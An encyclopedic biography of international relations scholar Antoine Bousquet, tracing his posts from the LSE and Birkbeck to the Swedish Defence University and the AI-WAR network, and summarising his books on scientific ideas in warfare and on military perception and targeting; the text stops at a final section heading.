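# Antoine Bousquet: his career and his work on war, science and technology

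## Who is Antoine Bousquet, and what posts has he held?

Antoine Bousquet is a scholar of international relations (IR), the study of politics between states and other actors across borders, including war. He studies how science and technology shape the way people understand and fight wars. He is Associate Professor in the Department of Political Science at the Swedish Defence University in Stockholm. He is known mainly for two books, *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2009, second edition 2022), a history of scientific ideas in Western military thought, and *The Eye of War* (2018), a history of the instruments armed forces use to see and locate their targets. Since 2026, he and his colleague Matthew Ford have also led a research network on artificial intelligence (AI) and war.

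Bousquet took up his Stockholm post in June 2021, after 14 years at the University of London, according to a May 2022 staff profile from the Swedish Defence University, *He wants to bridge war studies and strategic thinking*. Some online biographies are out of date and still place him at Birkbeck, a college of the University of London. For example, the New Centre, a teaching and research institute, introduces him as a Reader there.

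### The London School of Economics and Christopher Coker

Bousquet came to the study of war through a course he took in 1999-2000, during his master's degree in international relations at the London School of Economics (LSE). The course was taught by Christopher Coker, a professor who constantly referred to philosophy, novels and popular culture when teaching strategy. Bousquet told E-International Relations, in its *Interview* (2024), that meeting Coker was the most important encounter of his intellectual life. It also changed his idea of what academic work could look like.

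He left academia after the master's degree and returned a few years later for a doctorate under Coker. His thesis is dated April 2007. He must have started in about 2003, because in the acknowledgements to *The Scientific Way of Warfare* he thanks his fellow research students for "the last four years". In the thesis he argues that the leading scientific ideas of each period since the seventeenth century, together with a key machine, have influenced how Western armies think and fight. Hurst and Columbia University Press published the book version in 2009.

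Coker seems to have influenced Bousquet more by giving him freedom than by teaching him a doctrine. In the 2024 interview, given not long after Coker's death, Bousquet described a "supportive but hands-off" supervisor who never pressed his own ideas on students and left him free to attempt a study of four hundred years of science and war. Bousquet's 2007 acknowledgements similarly say that Coker kept faith in the project even when he was unsure where it was going. Acknowledgements are written to thank people, and all the testimony here about Coker's influence is Bousquet's own, but he has given much the same account three times over seventeen years, and the thesis is consistent with it. Its review of earlier literature includes a diagram of Coker's metaphors of war. Alongside later chapters on military organisation, it also contains a picture of the Mandelbrot set (a famous fractal) and a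 plot of a pendulum running down, which few supervisors in a politics department would have allowed. Bousquet asked another reader, Neil Wells, for advice on how he had interpreted and presented the scientific theories.

That freedom mattered because much of IR concentrated on language and social meaning when he entered the field. Bousquet says that scholars who wanted to examine how a machine worked were accused of technological determinism, the mistaken belief that technology alone decides how societies develop. He thinks the field has since improved, mainly through contact with science and technology studies, which examines how scientific knowledge and technical systems come about. He welcomes younger scholars who are willing to learn how the technology works, and he regards the gap between technical knowledge and the social sciences as a serious problem well beyond IR.

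His connection to IR has always been a little loose. In his thesis, Bousquet set aside the questions IR students of war most often ask, about its causes, its moral justification and the laws that regulate it, and placed the work in the literature on the history of war. He added that most professional historians would not accept its final chapters as history, because they deal with the present. In his staff profile he called himself a political scientist trained in IR who does not feel "narrowly defined by that".

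### Birkbeck, 2007 to 2021

Bousquet had been at Birkbeck for fourteen years by June 2021, so he must have taken his first post there in 2007, at about the time he finished his thesis. By November 2008 he was a lecturer in international relations, according to *Fourth Generation Warfare and Feral Cities* (2008), a note on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The note was about a London event where he spoke alongside Geoff Manaugh, who wrote the blog BLDGBLOG. The event took half its title from Bousquet's thesis, and his book was not yet out.

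He then climbed most of the British academic ladder, whose titles can mislead readers from elsewhere. A Lecturer in Britain is not a temporary teacher. The title usually belongs to the first permanent post, roughly that of an assistant professor in the United States. Above it come Senior Lecturer, then Reader, a rank that universities traditionally gave for distinction in research, and finally Professor. The University of Kent's *Academic promotions for POLIR staff*, a notice from its politics school, has staff moving up to the same three senior ranks in October 2019. (Some British universities have since replaced Senior Lecturer and Reader with the American-sounding Associate Professor.)

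| Post at Birkbeck | What dates it |
|---|---|
| Lecturer in International Relations | Held in November 2008, and probably from 2007 |
| Senior Lecturer | Held shortly before *The Eye of War* came out in 2018 |
| Reader | Held after the book came out and before he left in June 2021 |
| Programme director, MSc War and Humanitarianism | Held while he was Reader |

The evidence for the middle of this sequence comes from short biographies. The research platform Glass Bead called him a Senior Lecturer when his second book was still forthcoming under another title, *The Martial Gaze*. Birkbeck's *Politics Academic Contributes to Media Futures Podcast*, an item about his appearance on a podcast about drones, came after the book was published and describes him as Reader and director of the interdisciplinary MSc War and Humanitarianism. He was therefore promoted to Reader no earlier than about 2017.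 He was still a Reader, one rank below professor, when he left the college.

Nearly all the work he is cited for dates from this period. Birkbeck's research repository holds two books and about fifteen articles and chapters from 2006 to 2020, not counting duplicates. The earliest is an article on Hiroshima and September 11 that he published as a doctoral student, so his current interest in nuclear weapons goes back to the start of his career. In 2008 he published articles on Cold War computing and on military organisation. Work on complexity theory and jihadist networks followed, and then an essay on the German writer Ernst Jünger in 2016.

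He wrote several of these pieces with other people, and three of his co-authors matter for his ideas:

- Simon Curtis was a fellow research student at the LSE and is now Associate Professor in International Relations at the University of Surrey, where he works on cities, infrastructure and great-power competition, as the University of Surrey's *Dr Simon Curtis* page sets out. In 2011 Bousquet and Curtis, in *Complexity theory, systems thinking and international relations*, assessed how far the concepts of complexity science had made their way into IR.
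- Jairus Grove is Professor of Political Science at the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa and directs the Hawai'i Research Center for Futures Studies. According to UH Mānoa's *Jairus Grove* page, his research centres on the "ecology and future of global warfare".
- Nisha Shah is Associate Professor in the School of Political Studies at the University of Ottawa, where she is tracing the history of the ethics of killing in war through the design of weapons, as the university's Centre for International Policy Studies (CIPS) describes her project. She is also the centre's Associate Director, according to CIPS's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

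Bousquet wrote the opening articles of two journal collections with Grove and Shah, one in 2017 and one in 2020. The 2020 article proposed an approach they call martial empiricism, which traces how war comes about and changes without starting from a definition of war.

### The move to Stockholm

Bousquet has said he made the move because he wanted to do something different and already knew several people at the Swedish Defence University whose work interested him. The institution, which grew out of a conventional war college, also attracted him. He considers it a real university now, one that takes military and strategic questions seriously and is willing to ask large questions about them. This is close to what he had valued in Coker's course twenty years earlier. He gave these reasons in a profile published by his employer, where a less flattering motive would be unlikely to appear, but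 they fit the work he had already been doing.

In autumn 2026 the Swedish Defence University listed him as *lektor* and *docent*. *Lektor* is his post, a permanent senior lectureship. *Docent* is a title that Swedish universities give to scholars whose research goes well beyond the doctorate, and they often translate it as Associate Professor. *How scientific ideas are reflected in practices of war*, the university's 2022 article on the second edition of his first book, gives his titles in English as "Associate Professor and Senior Lecturer". His move from Reader to Associate Professor was therefore not a demotion, since the titles belong to different academic systems.

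In May 2024 Bousquet was also Director of Studies in the Political Science department, a role that at a Swedish university usually involves organising the department's teaching. His staff profile listed the title in June 2024, but he probably no longer holds it, since the university's listings from autumn 2026 leave it out. Biographies that still call him Director of Studies are most likely repeating the 2024 description.

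Since the move, he has published the second edition of *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2022) and worked on a book about nuclear weapons and nuclear thought. In May 2022 he hoped to finish that book the following year, but he was still writing it in May 2024. His books usually take a long time, and nine years separate the first two. He says this is because he reads as widely as he can before looking for connections, and does not know at the start of a project how long it will take.

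### The AI-WAR network

In his newest role, Bousquet co-directs AI-WAR, a network for studying AI and autonomous systems in war, with Matthew Ford. Ford is Associate Professor in War Studies at the same university and wrote *War in the Smartphone Age*. According to Hurst's *Matthew Ford* page, his research focuses on technology and the conduct of war.

The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program – Humanity and Society (WASP-HS) is giving the network SEK 1.5 million over three years from July 2026, according to the Swedish Defence University's announcement, *New research network to explore AI and warfare*. WASP-HS is a national Swedish programme that studies how AI affects individuals, organisations and society, and how human values can shape the technology. The Wallenberg Foundations launched it in 2019 and fund it. The grant comes to SEK 500,000 a year, which cannot support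 a research team but can pay for the annual workshops, small targeted grants, help in spreading results and seminar series that people can attend in person or online, all of which the organisers promise.

Bousquet's case for the network is that AI is spreading through military work, from software that supports commanders' decisions to autonomous machines, and that its social, ethical, political and strategic consequences call for the social sciences and humanities to work together. Research on the subject exists but lies scattered across disciplines. The network is meant to give Swedish researchers a common meeting place, connect them with colleagues in the Nordic countries and further afield, prepare joint funding applications and contribute to public debate. The Swedish Defence University's *AI-WAR* page invites work on a wide range of topics:

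- AI in military decision-making
- autonomous weapons and human control over them
- the changing character of war
- the ethics and law of military AI
- security policy and international relations
- military innovation and defence planning
- the effects on society of using AI in conflict

Doctoral students and other researchers in these areas can join. The list of areas covers almost everyone in the field, which suits a network, but an outsider can learn little from it about the directors' own views.

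WASP-HS is separately funding two doctoral students at the university, who will write theses on AI and war with Bousquet as their primary supervisor. They were due to start in autumn 2026. The Swedish Defence University's advertisement, *PhD positions in War Studies with specialisation in AI* (2025), offered four years of full-time study, with three quarters of the time for the thesis and the rest for courses. Students could also do some teaching, which would extend their employment to at most five years. The starting salary was SEK 31,500 a month. Four years of that salary for one student come to about SEK 1.5 million, as much as the whole network grant, so the two doctorates are the larger investment in new research. The students belong to the Department of War Studies, where Ford works, while Bousquet is in a different department.

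The network opened its seminar series on 8 October 2026 with two speakers who disagree about what should worry people when algorithms enter decisions to use force. Bousquet hosted the event. Elke Schwarz, Professor of Political Theory at Queen Mary University of London and Vice-Chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, works on how military AI affects moral responsibility, and asks who answers for the result if a machine takes over targeting. Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force intelligence officer who now runs the AI strategy firm Cassi, assumes that machines will make judgements in war. According to the Swedish Defence University's *Open seminar* notice, he sees the problem as how to combine human and machine judgement so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. The two views do not directly contradict each other. A mixed team of people and machines might choose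 targets more accurately than people alone and still leave nobody clearly answerable for a mistake, so evidence of better performance would not by itself settle Schwarz's question.

The network's second seminar, on 13 November, was about drone crews in Ukraine. Olga Matveieva, a sociologist at Paderborn University and Dnipro University of Technology, and Vasil Navumau, a research fellow at the University of Siegen, had interviewed twelve drone operators serving in active combat. They found that most of the operators' work is maintenance, repair and coordination, whereas debates about keeping a "human in the loop" (a person who approves or can stop an attack) usually focus on the single decision to kill. Crews fly a changing mix of state-issued systems, commercial quadcopters and equipment from volunteers, which they have to keep adapting to jamming, damage and supply failures. According to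 the Swedish Defence University's *Open seminar* notice for that date, the two researchers conclude that operators become components of the system, which degrades when they are exhausted and recovers when they rotate out and rest. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common this is along the front, but they give a reason to doubt that requiring human approval secures much control when the operator is exhausted.

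## How does Bousquet think science has shaped warfare?

In *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, Bousquet links each period's science to its armies through a key machine that people used as both a tool and a model. Educated people in the eighteenth century used clockwork to explain the planets, the human body and good government, and they admired armies that moved like clockwork. The engine, the computer and the network later replaced the clock as the key machine. Bousquet presents the whole tradition as the state's attempt to turn violence into "a rational instrument of policy".

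The underlying practical problem is disorder. Battle breaks armies up, and a commander cannot use an army that has broken up. Bousquet follows the historian Martin van Creveld, who argued that commanders can deal with uncertainty in two basic ways. They can centralise, collecting the information and making the decisions themselves, or decentralise, so that parts of the army can act sensibly without waiting for orders. Bousquet divides modern warfare into four regimes, which deal with disorder differently.

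| Regime | Machine | Science | Military form | Answer to disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Clock | Newtonian mechanics | Drilled armies of the eighteenth century | Fix every movement in advance |
| Thermodynamic | Engine | Energy and entropy | Industrial mass war | Mobilise more energy, and let some units adapt |
| Cybernetic | Computer | Information and feedback | Cold War command and control | Measure and correct from the centre |
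| Chaoplexic | Network | Chaos and complexity | Decentralised forces and swarms | Let units organise themselves |

Coker had already matched the clock, the steam engine and the computer to periods of war. Bousquet added the network because he thought the implications of chaos and complexity science for control were very different from those of cybernetics, the mid-century science of control through information feedback.

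Bousquet describes the link between science and warfare as "resonance", an idea he borrows from the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, in which two sets of ideas strengthen each other and the historian does not have to say which came first. This can happen through metaphor. Someone who thinks of an army as a clock will pay attention to timing and is likely to overlook initiative. This approach avoids technological determinism, but it makes his argument hard to test, because a reader who looked hard enough could find some likeness between almost any army and the machines of its day. His case is strongest where soldiers or their advisers knowingly took up the science, which they did much more in some of the four regimes than in others.

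### The clock and the engine

Bousquet treats the army of Frederick the Great, king of Prussia from 1740 to 1786, as his model of mechanistic warfare. Its regulations of 1743 divided the handling of a musket into tiny steps, including thirteen just to raise it to the shoulder. By the end of Frederick's reign, soldiers marched at 75 steps a minute, and he timed their firing with his watch. Elite troops could fire seven blank rounds a minute in exercises, but no more than three live rounds in battle. Because the soldiers had rehearsed everything, Frederick could control a large army amid smoke and noise, but the army could hardly change its plan once the fighting began.

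Frederick could have built such an army without the example of the clock. Maurice of Nassau, a Dutch commander, had introduced systematic drill more than a century earlier. Muskets were too inaccurate to be much use except in volleys, and officers had to worry constantly about desertion. Bousquet mentions all these reasons. In support of the comparison, he cites two French officers who visited Prussia in 1786 and wrote that a soldier's legs "seem to act by clockwork". But their remark is evidence of how visitors saw the army, which is weaker than evidence of why Frederick built it that way.

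Military theory offers firmer evidence, because the Prussian writer Dietrich von Bülow plainly applied a law of physics to strategy. He proposed that an army's strength falls with the square of the length of its line of operations (roughly, its distance from its base), just as gravity weakens with the square of distance. An army twice as far from its base would be a quarter as strong. Bülow justified this by arguing that war had become little more than the pushing and pulling of physical masses.

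Thermodynamics, the study of heat, work and energy, developed alongside the steam engine in the nineteenth century. Its second law holds that usable energy runs down and disorder grows, which ended the picture of the universe as a clock that would run for ever. Bousquet sees the same concern with energy in industrial war. States mobilised railways, factories and whole populations, and built ever more powerful weapons, up to the atomic bomb. The supplies armies needed also changed. In 1870-71, food and fodder made up over nine tenths of what the German army consumed. In 1916, two thirds of a British division's supplies were ammunition, engineering materials and other equipment. Governments centralised their economies to sustain the war effort, while chaos at the front meant that some decisions had to be left to lower ranks. The German army, in particular, used *Auftragstaktik*, in which a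 commander sets the objective and subordinates decide how to reach it.

The weakest part of this account is the reading of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*. Clausewitz gave the name "friction" to the small mishaps that add up and slow an army down, and he thought chance was everywhere in war. Bousquet finds thermodynamic ideas here, because friction and chance belong to war itself and no plan can remove them. Chet Richards, a close associate of the American strategist John Boyd, disagreed in his review of the first edition. In the extract in Zenpundit's *Chet Richards*, he calls this "a stretch", since Clausewitz died in 1831, some twenty years before the first publications on thermodynamics. (The French engineer Sadi Carnot had published his essay on heat engines in 1824, but few people read it at the time.)

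Richards adds that Bousquet says later analysts and generals, including Boyd, made this connection. That is a fair defence of the claim that Clausewitz's ideas turned out to fit the later science, but it doesn't show that the science influenced him. The fit is also rather loose. In a later chapter, Bousquet draws on the historian Alan Beyerchen, who uses chaos theory to interpret Clausewitz's ideas about friction and chance. If the same ideas fit two regimes, they can't be very strong evidence for either.

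### The computer and the SAGE system

With the computer the evidence gets much better, because the American military employed the scientists and paid for the machines. Bousquet gives particular attention to SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence system that the US Air Force announced in about 1957. Jet bombers carrying nuclear weapons had left too little time for existing command systems to detect and intercept an attack. SAGE worked as a loop:

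1. Radar stations sent their readings to a central computer over telephone lines.
2. The computer calculated the positions and speeds of many aircraft at once and displayed them on screens.
3. Operators pointed light guns at the screens to pick out an aircraft and ask for more information.
4. The system passed the target data to fighter aircraft or missile units, while new radar readings kept coming in.

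Most computers at the time processed jobs in batches and printed the results later. SAGE had to respond while the aircraft were still moving, so its engineers had to develop live screens and new ways of sending data. Bousquet is most interested in the change from command to command and control. A traditional commander planned the battle, gave the orders and could then do little to intervene. With continuous feedback, a commander can compare what is happening with what should be happening and correct the difference, as a thermostat does. This is negative feedback, the basic idea of early cybernetics.

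SAGE cost between 8 and 12 billion dollars, more than the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. It was obsolete by the time the Air Force completed it in 1963, because the Soviet Union by then had intercontinental missiles, which SAGE could not stop. The idea of automated central control lasted much longer, and in 1962 the US had already begun a command-and-control network that would eventually cover the world.

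Militaries adopted new methods of analysis alongside the machines. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run existing forces better, had succeeded in the Second World War. On its practitioners' advice, British aircraft set their depth charges to explode at a shallower depth, and their attacks on submarines improved so much that the German military suspected a new explosive. Systems analysts, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute created by the US Air Force, went further and compared weapon systems that did not yet exist. Robert McNamara brought their methods into the Pentagon when he became Secretary of Defense in 1961. Bousquet thinks the early successes owed a lot to the setting, because the sea and the air are simpler and more uniform than land, which makes war there easier to model.

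### Why the methods failed in Vietnam

In Vietnam the US tried the same methods against guerrillas, in a war with no clear front. The most striking case is Igloo White, an air operation against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese supply route. The operation ran from 1967 to 1972 and cost nearly a billion dollars a year. Sensors picked up sound, heat, vibration and the smell of urine. A control centre in Thailand turned the signals into targets for patrolling jets and could release their bombs remotely.

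It was less successful than the official figures suggested. The Air Force reported destroying more trucks in 1970 than people believed existed in all of North Vietnam, but observers identified far fewer wrecks, and the North Vietnamese had learned to fool the sensors. In 1972 they carried out major tank and artillery operations in the South, which would have been very difficult if the official 90 per cent success rate had been right.

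The feedback loop was complete, but the readings fed into it were false. Infantry units on the ground also reported false figures, wildly inflating their counts of enemy dead under pressure to meet targets. The volume of data also caused problems. The US Army had one radio set for every 4.5 soldiers in Vietnam, compared with one for every 38.6 in the Second World War, yet reports of enemy positions often arrived too late to use. Bousquet cites a National Security Council official's estimate that 95 per cent of the American intelligence effort went into collecting information and only 5 per cent into analysing it.

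Bousquet does not claim that this explains the whole defeat. He says the US lost the war politically, and that misplaced faith in technical methods led its planners to overestimate what military means alone could achieve. Still, they could hardly have done without statistics. Even Van Creveld, a severe critic of the American system, accepted that it was extremely difficult to follow such a war in any other way.

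The 1991 Gulf War also limits the case against cybernetic warfare, because American centralised methods worked very well there, in open desert, against an Iraqi army that was itself rigid and centralised. Phil Clare, a former Royal Air Force logistics officer, reports in his Wavell Room review of the second edition, *#WavellReviews "The Scientific Way of Warfare"* (2022), that Bousquet thinks the war merely showed a good cybernetic regime could defeat a bad one. The case is therefore mainly about dispersed enemies in complicated surroundings, where much of what matters is hard to count.

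### John Boyd and network-centric warfare

The fourth regime starts from a different view of uncertainty, drawn from chaos theory and complexity science, which Bousquet treats together as chaoplexity. Chaos theorists found that systems governed by exact rules can still be unpredictable, because tiny differences at the start grow until long-range forecasts are useless. Complexity scientists study systems such as ant colonies, in which many simple parts produce organised behaviour with nobody in charge. Ants leave scent trails for others to follow, and the colony soon finds the shortest route even though no single ant knows the terrain.

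Among military thinkers, Bousquet draws here mainly on John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot. Boyd described conflict as a contest between OODA loops, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Bousquet thinks the most important step is orientation, in which people interpret what they see through their experience, culture and existing ideas. He thinks many of Boyd's readers missed this and took the theory to mean that the faster side wins. In Boyd's loop, people can discard their whole picture of the situation and build a new one, whereas a thermostat corrects a room's temperature but can never change what it measures. To win, a side should act so quickly and irregularly that the enemy cannot build a new picture in time and keeps relying on one that no longer fits.

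Boyd supported this with the second law of thermodynamics. He reasoned that a closed system tends towards disorder, so a closed way of thinking will drift further from reality until somebody rebuilds it. This is only an analogy, since the law concerns heat and energy, not beliefs. The advice does not depend on the analogy, because an army that fits every report into its old plan is in trouble either way.

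Network-centric warfare, which appeared in the late 1990s and soon became official Pentagon doctrine, looked like the arrival of chaoplexic warfare. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set it out in a 1998 article. They proposed linking sensors, commanders and weapons in a single network, so that all units would share the same picture of the battle. Units could then coordinate among themselves without waiting for detailed orders, an ability Cebrowski and Garstka called self-synchronisation. They cited complexity theory as the reason this would work, so in this case military thinkers clearly borrowed from science.

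Bousquet thinks the advocates of network-centric warfare borrowed the language of chaos and complexity science but kept much of the old aim. Cebrowski and Garstka wanted information to approach perfect relevance and accuracy with no delay, an ambition close to the one behind SAGE. If war behaves chaotically, even excellent information will not give good long-range forecasts, though Bousquet allows that short-term prediction may be possible. As Boyd warned, a fixed model of the battle also goes out of date, however much data people feed into it. Enemies can fool sensors, and two units can read the same data differently, so more information can leave an army more confused.

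The network also made centralisation easier. A general who can see what a platoon leader sees can more easily give that leader orders, and senior headquarters can decide how much of the picture each unit receives. Some of the doctrine's leading theorists admitted in 2001 that handling more information faster generally makes centralised decisions more feasible. German commanders in the Second World War delegated because they assumed that the people on the spot knew more, a reason that disappears once headquarters believes it has the best information. Clare at first thought Bousquet's criticism of the doctrine was overdone, but he concluded in Wavell Room that it is important to understand why the doctrine failed.

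### Jihadist networks and complexity in IR

When Bousquet finished his thesis in 2007, many commentators thought non-state groups were better examples of chaoplexic warfare than any army. He describes al-Qaeda as a set of networks with different degrees of control. The members of each cell worked closely together, the wider movement hardly coordinated, and the leadership around Osama bin Laden was in between. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the September 11 attacks, said that the pilots made the final choice of targets and that he learned of their choice only in July 2001. He was in American custody when he gave this account and may have wanted to protect others, so it is weak evidence on its own.

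Bousquet returned to the subject in a 2012 article on the self-organising dynamics of "leaderless jihad". The former CIA officer Marc Sageman had popularised the phrase for attacks by small groups that take no orders from al-Qaeda's leaders. A year earlier, in *Beyond models and metaphors*, Bousquet and Simon Curtis had made the broader case for complexity theory in international relations. In both articles Bousquet uses the theory himself to explain the world, whereas his thesis mainly studies what soldiers do with it.

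Bousquet told E-International Relations in 2024 that he had worried about a fatal contradiction, because he was criticising chaoplexic warfare with chaoplexity's own concepts. He now thinks nobody can avoid this, because people always think with the categories of their time and can at best examine those categories and push at their limits. That is reasonable, but it does not quite remove the difficulty. One of the thesis's main complaints about network-centric warfare is that it applied complexity theory badly. The complaint would not apply to an army that used the theory well, and he would still need to show that such an army wins wars.

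### AI, Ukraine and the limits of a state army

By the second edition, Bousquet had become more doubtful about the goal itself. Supporters of network-centric warfare had hailed the quick invasion of Iraq in 2003 as proof of the doctrine, but the US military dropped the name as the war went wrong. The counterinsurgency and counterterrorism specialists who followed still talked about networks and decentralisation. Bousquet told the Swedish Defence University in 2022 that Western militaries had pursued this promise for 20 to 30 years without fulfilling it, and that he could still find no rival to it in military thinking.

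Bousquet also extended the second edition to cover AI and robotics. In the 2024 interview he said that these technologies are central to a new wave of military concepts, all of which draw on chaoplexity. He named three:

- **Decision-centric warfare** aims to give commanders more options, with help from AI and autonomous systems, while making the enemy's decisions harder.
- **Mosaic warfare** replaces a few expensive, multi-purpose weapons with many simpler units that commanders can combine as they need.
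- **Hyperwar** is fighting at such speed that machines make most of the decisions.

He therefore treats military AI as a continuation of the fourth regime rather than a fifth. This may be too simple, because software that gathers every sensor's data for a headquarters has at least as much in common with SAGE as with a swarm.

Bousquet accepts that real wars mix the regimes. He told E-International Relations that trenches, machine guns and heavy artillery exist alongside drone swarms and cyber-attacks in Ukraine, so it is better to think of the regimes as layers than as stages that replace each other. He thought it was probably too simple to credit Ukraine's early successes to decentralised command and blame Russia's failures on hierarchy, but that commentators did so quickly showed how strongly chaoplexity influences military thinking. Layering makes his scheme more realistic but also harder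 to refute, because almost any mixture of old and new weapons will fit.

Bousquet thinks the promise went unmet because armies belong to states, and states are hierarchical by nature. He told the Swedish Defence University that an army that became a true network might stop obeying the government, and "maybe we wouldn't like that". Hardly anyone, for example, would want local commanders to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But his thesis also contains examples of a middle course. German commanders worked within a strict hierarchy and still let subordinates choose their own methods. The American analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who promoted swarming, also wanted a mixture of network and hierarchy. Even if Bousquet is right that no state can have a fully networked army, a state can set the goals and let its soldiers choose how to achieve them, which leaves room for much more delegation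 than network-centric warfare delivered.

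## What does Bousquet say about seeing and targeting in war?

In *The Eye of War* (2018), Bousquet turns from how armies organise themselves to how they find their targets. He asks how armed forces became able to attack almost anything on the planet that they can perceive, a condition he calls global targeting. American officials had wanted this for decades. In 1978 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, said the department hoped to see every high-value target on the battlefield at any time, hit whatever it could see and destroy whatever it could hit, according to Drone Wars UK's *Book review* (2020). By 2014 the US Air Force said it could hold "any target on the planet at risk".

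The shrinking of the "kill box" illustrates the change. A kill box is a marked-off volume in which aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination with the commander who set it up. In a passage of the book quoted in Mariutti's *O Olho da Guerra* (2023), Bousquet says that a kill box in the 1991 Gulf War covered roughly the area of New York City. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was smaller and more flexible. Drones then reduced it, at least in principle, to one person's body and took it outside declared war zones.

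Bousquet calls this union of seeing and destroying the "martial gaze". He takes the idea of a logistics of perception from the French theorist Paul Virilio, and uses it to cover the sensing, imaging and mapping that armed forces use to find targets. The book has a chapter each on sensing, imaging and mapping, preceded by one on perspective and followed by one on hiding. Drones appear only briefly, despite the subtitle, *Military Perception from the Telescope to the Drone*. In *Returning the Gaze*, Bousquet (2019) called the subtitle a "sop" to academic marketing and said he had begun the project before drones became a subject of sustained academic study.

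### Perspective

Bousquet's account starts with the artists of Renaissance Italy, who worked out how to draw a scene exactly as it would look from one fixed point. He discusses them in the book's first chapter and in *The perspectival eye*, an essay published by Glass Bead. The architect Filippo Brunelleschi demonstrated the technique in Florence around 1425, and Leon Battista Alberti wrote down the rules in 1435. Alberti imagined straight lines running from the eye to every point in the scene, forming a pyramid. The picture is a flat slice through that pyramid. By similar triangles, an object of height *H* at distance *D* appears on a picture plane at distance *d* with height *h* = *dH*/*D*, so an object twice as far away looks half as tall.

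The equation also works backwards, so anyone with an accurate drawing and the distances can calculate the real sizes, as surveyors do. In 1625 Pietro Accolti explained how to reconstruct the layout of a fortress from a perspective drawing. Scouts could therefore draw a fortress from a safe distance, and the army could turn the drawing into a map for a siege.

Perspective also made seeing into a procedure. The German artist Albrecht Dürer described a device in which a string replaced the line of sight. The user stretched it to one point of the object after another and recorded where it crossed a frame, without needing to know any geometry. Bousquet sees this as the start of the long transfer of perception from people to machines, because a machine can carry out a procedure that no longer depends on human judgement.

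In *When Looks Can Kill*, a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Feuer (2019) finds the link between Renaissance perspective and today's targeting "a little strained" and too general to deserve a whole chapter. She is partly right. The chapter helps explain what Bousquet says about images and maps, because computer vision and photogrammetry (measurement from photographs) use the geometry that grew out of perspective. It explains much less about radar, which, as he accepts in his essay, rests on different science.

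### Sensing and the four orders of targeting

Bousquet traces the sensors armies use to detect things, from the telescope, unveiled in 1608, to infrared detectors that work in the dark, sonar that works under water and radar that works through cloud. In the same chapter he describes how armies connected sensors to weapons. He had set this out in an earlier article, Bousquet (2017), *Lethal visions: the eye as function of the weapon*, where he distinguishes four successive "orders of targeting".

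| Order | What it does | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming | Aligns the line of sight with the line of fire | The shot goes where the shooter is looking |
| Ranging | Measures the distance to the target | A shell falls as it flies, so the gunner must raise the barrel to suit the distance |
| Tracking | Follows a moving target and predicts its path | The target moves while the shell is in the air |
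| Guiding | Steers the weapon to the target's position | The weapon can correct its course after launch |

People began to lose their place in the process because fast targets were hard to track. An aircraft flying at 200 metres a second covers two kilometres in ten seconds, so a gunner whose shell takes that long to arrive has to aim two kilometres ahead of it. As aircraft grew faster, human reflexes could not keep up, so armies gave the work to radar and computers that controlled the guns.

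The oddest case in the book is a missile guidance system that the American psychologist B. F. Skinner worked on in the 1940s. He trained pigeons to peck at the image of a target on a screen, and planned to put three in the nose of a missile and steer it by their combined pecks. The US government spent $25,000 on the project before cancelling it. Skinner chose pigeons on the grounds that a pigeon "can be made into a machine", reasoning that supports Bousquet's argument even though Feuer calls some of these inventions ridiculous. By the Vietnam War, the television-guided Walleye bomb could do the same job.

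### Imaging and mapping

People who were never near a target can study an image of it, copy the image and pass it on. Aerial photography made this a routine part of war. By the end of the First World War, the French army was taking up to ten thousand photographs a day. The German fighter pilot Manfred von Richthofen thought a photographic plate was often worth more than a downed enemy aircraft. During the Cold War, satellites extended this surveillance over borders that aircraft could not safely cross. American satellites can now reportedly pick out details of 10 centimetres or less.

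Digital images brought a further change because computers can process them without a person looking. Bousquet describes machines that can increasingly identify what an image contains and act on the result. Gorgon Stare, an American surveillance system with up to twelve cameras, could film an entire city at once. No team of analysts could watch that much video closely, so armed forces have a reason to automate the task.

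A photograph of an enemy gun is of little use to artillery several miles away without a map to fix the gun's exact position. The French army entered the First World War with an obsolete map at a scale of 1:80,000, on which a millimetre stands for 80 metres. It was good enough for marching, but not for shelling a trench the gunners could not see. In the Second World War, the German, British, Russian and American militaries together printed more than three billion map sheets.

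Surveyors eventually laid a grid over the whole planet, giving every place its own coordinates. Soldiers use these to find their way, and guided bombs use them to find their targets. GPS depends on very accurate clocks, because a receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. According to Feuer, the satellites' clocks drift by less than a second in 300,000 years. That is about nine billionths of a second a day, and light travels a little under three metres in that time. Geographic information systems store map data digitally, so the map can be updated as new reports come in.

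Together, the three activities let a weapon hit a target that the person firing it has never seen. Mariutti gives a rough measure of the improvement in accuracy, saying that destroying one building took about 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and about 300 in Vietnam, but takes one guided missile today.

### Hiding

European soldiers wore bright uniforms until late in the nineteenth century, and Bousquet thinks they had sensible reasons. Colour raised morale, made men look more frightening and helped them recognise their own side through the smoke. Long-range rifles then made it dangerous to stand out, and smokeless powder meant that a hidden marksman's shot no longer gave him away.

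Modern camouflage dates from the First World War. The French army recruited cubist painters to disguise guns, troops and even horses, and armies replaced shattered trees with hollow copies that held snipers or observers. The best methods exploited a weakness in a particular kind of seeing. "Dazzle" paint, the jagged stripes on some warships, made a ship more conspicuous, if anything, but it also made the ship's course hard to judge, which disrupted the tracking an enemy gunner relied on to aim ahead of the ship. Camouflage against aircraft had to deal with two kinds of observer. An analyst could study a photograph at leisure, but a bomber crew had only seconds, so a disguise that failed to fool the analyst might still delay the crew long enough to spoil the attack.

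Each success in hiding led the other side to build new sensors. Radar made much painted camouflage useless, and engineers responded with stealth aircraft shaped to avoid it. Decoys imitate what a sensor is built to detect, as when a pilot releases flares to draw off a heat-seeking missile. Other fighters gave up the technical contest and dispersed into jungles, mountains and cities. In the most extreme case, which Bousquet, borrowing from the philosopher Reza Negarestani, calls "hypercamouflage", attackers pass as ordinary members of society until they strike.

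### From better sensors to the end of the battlefield

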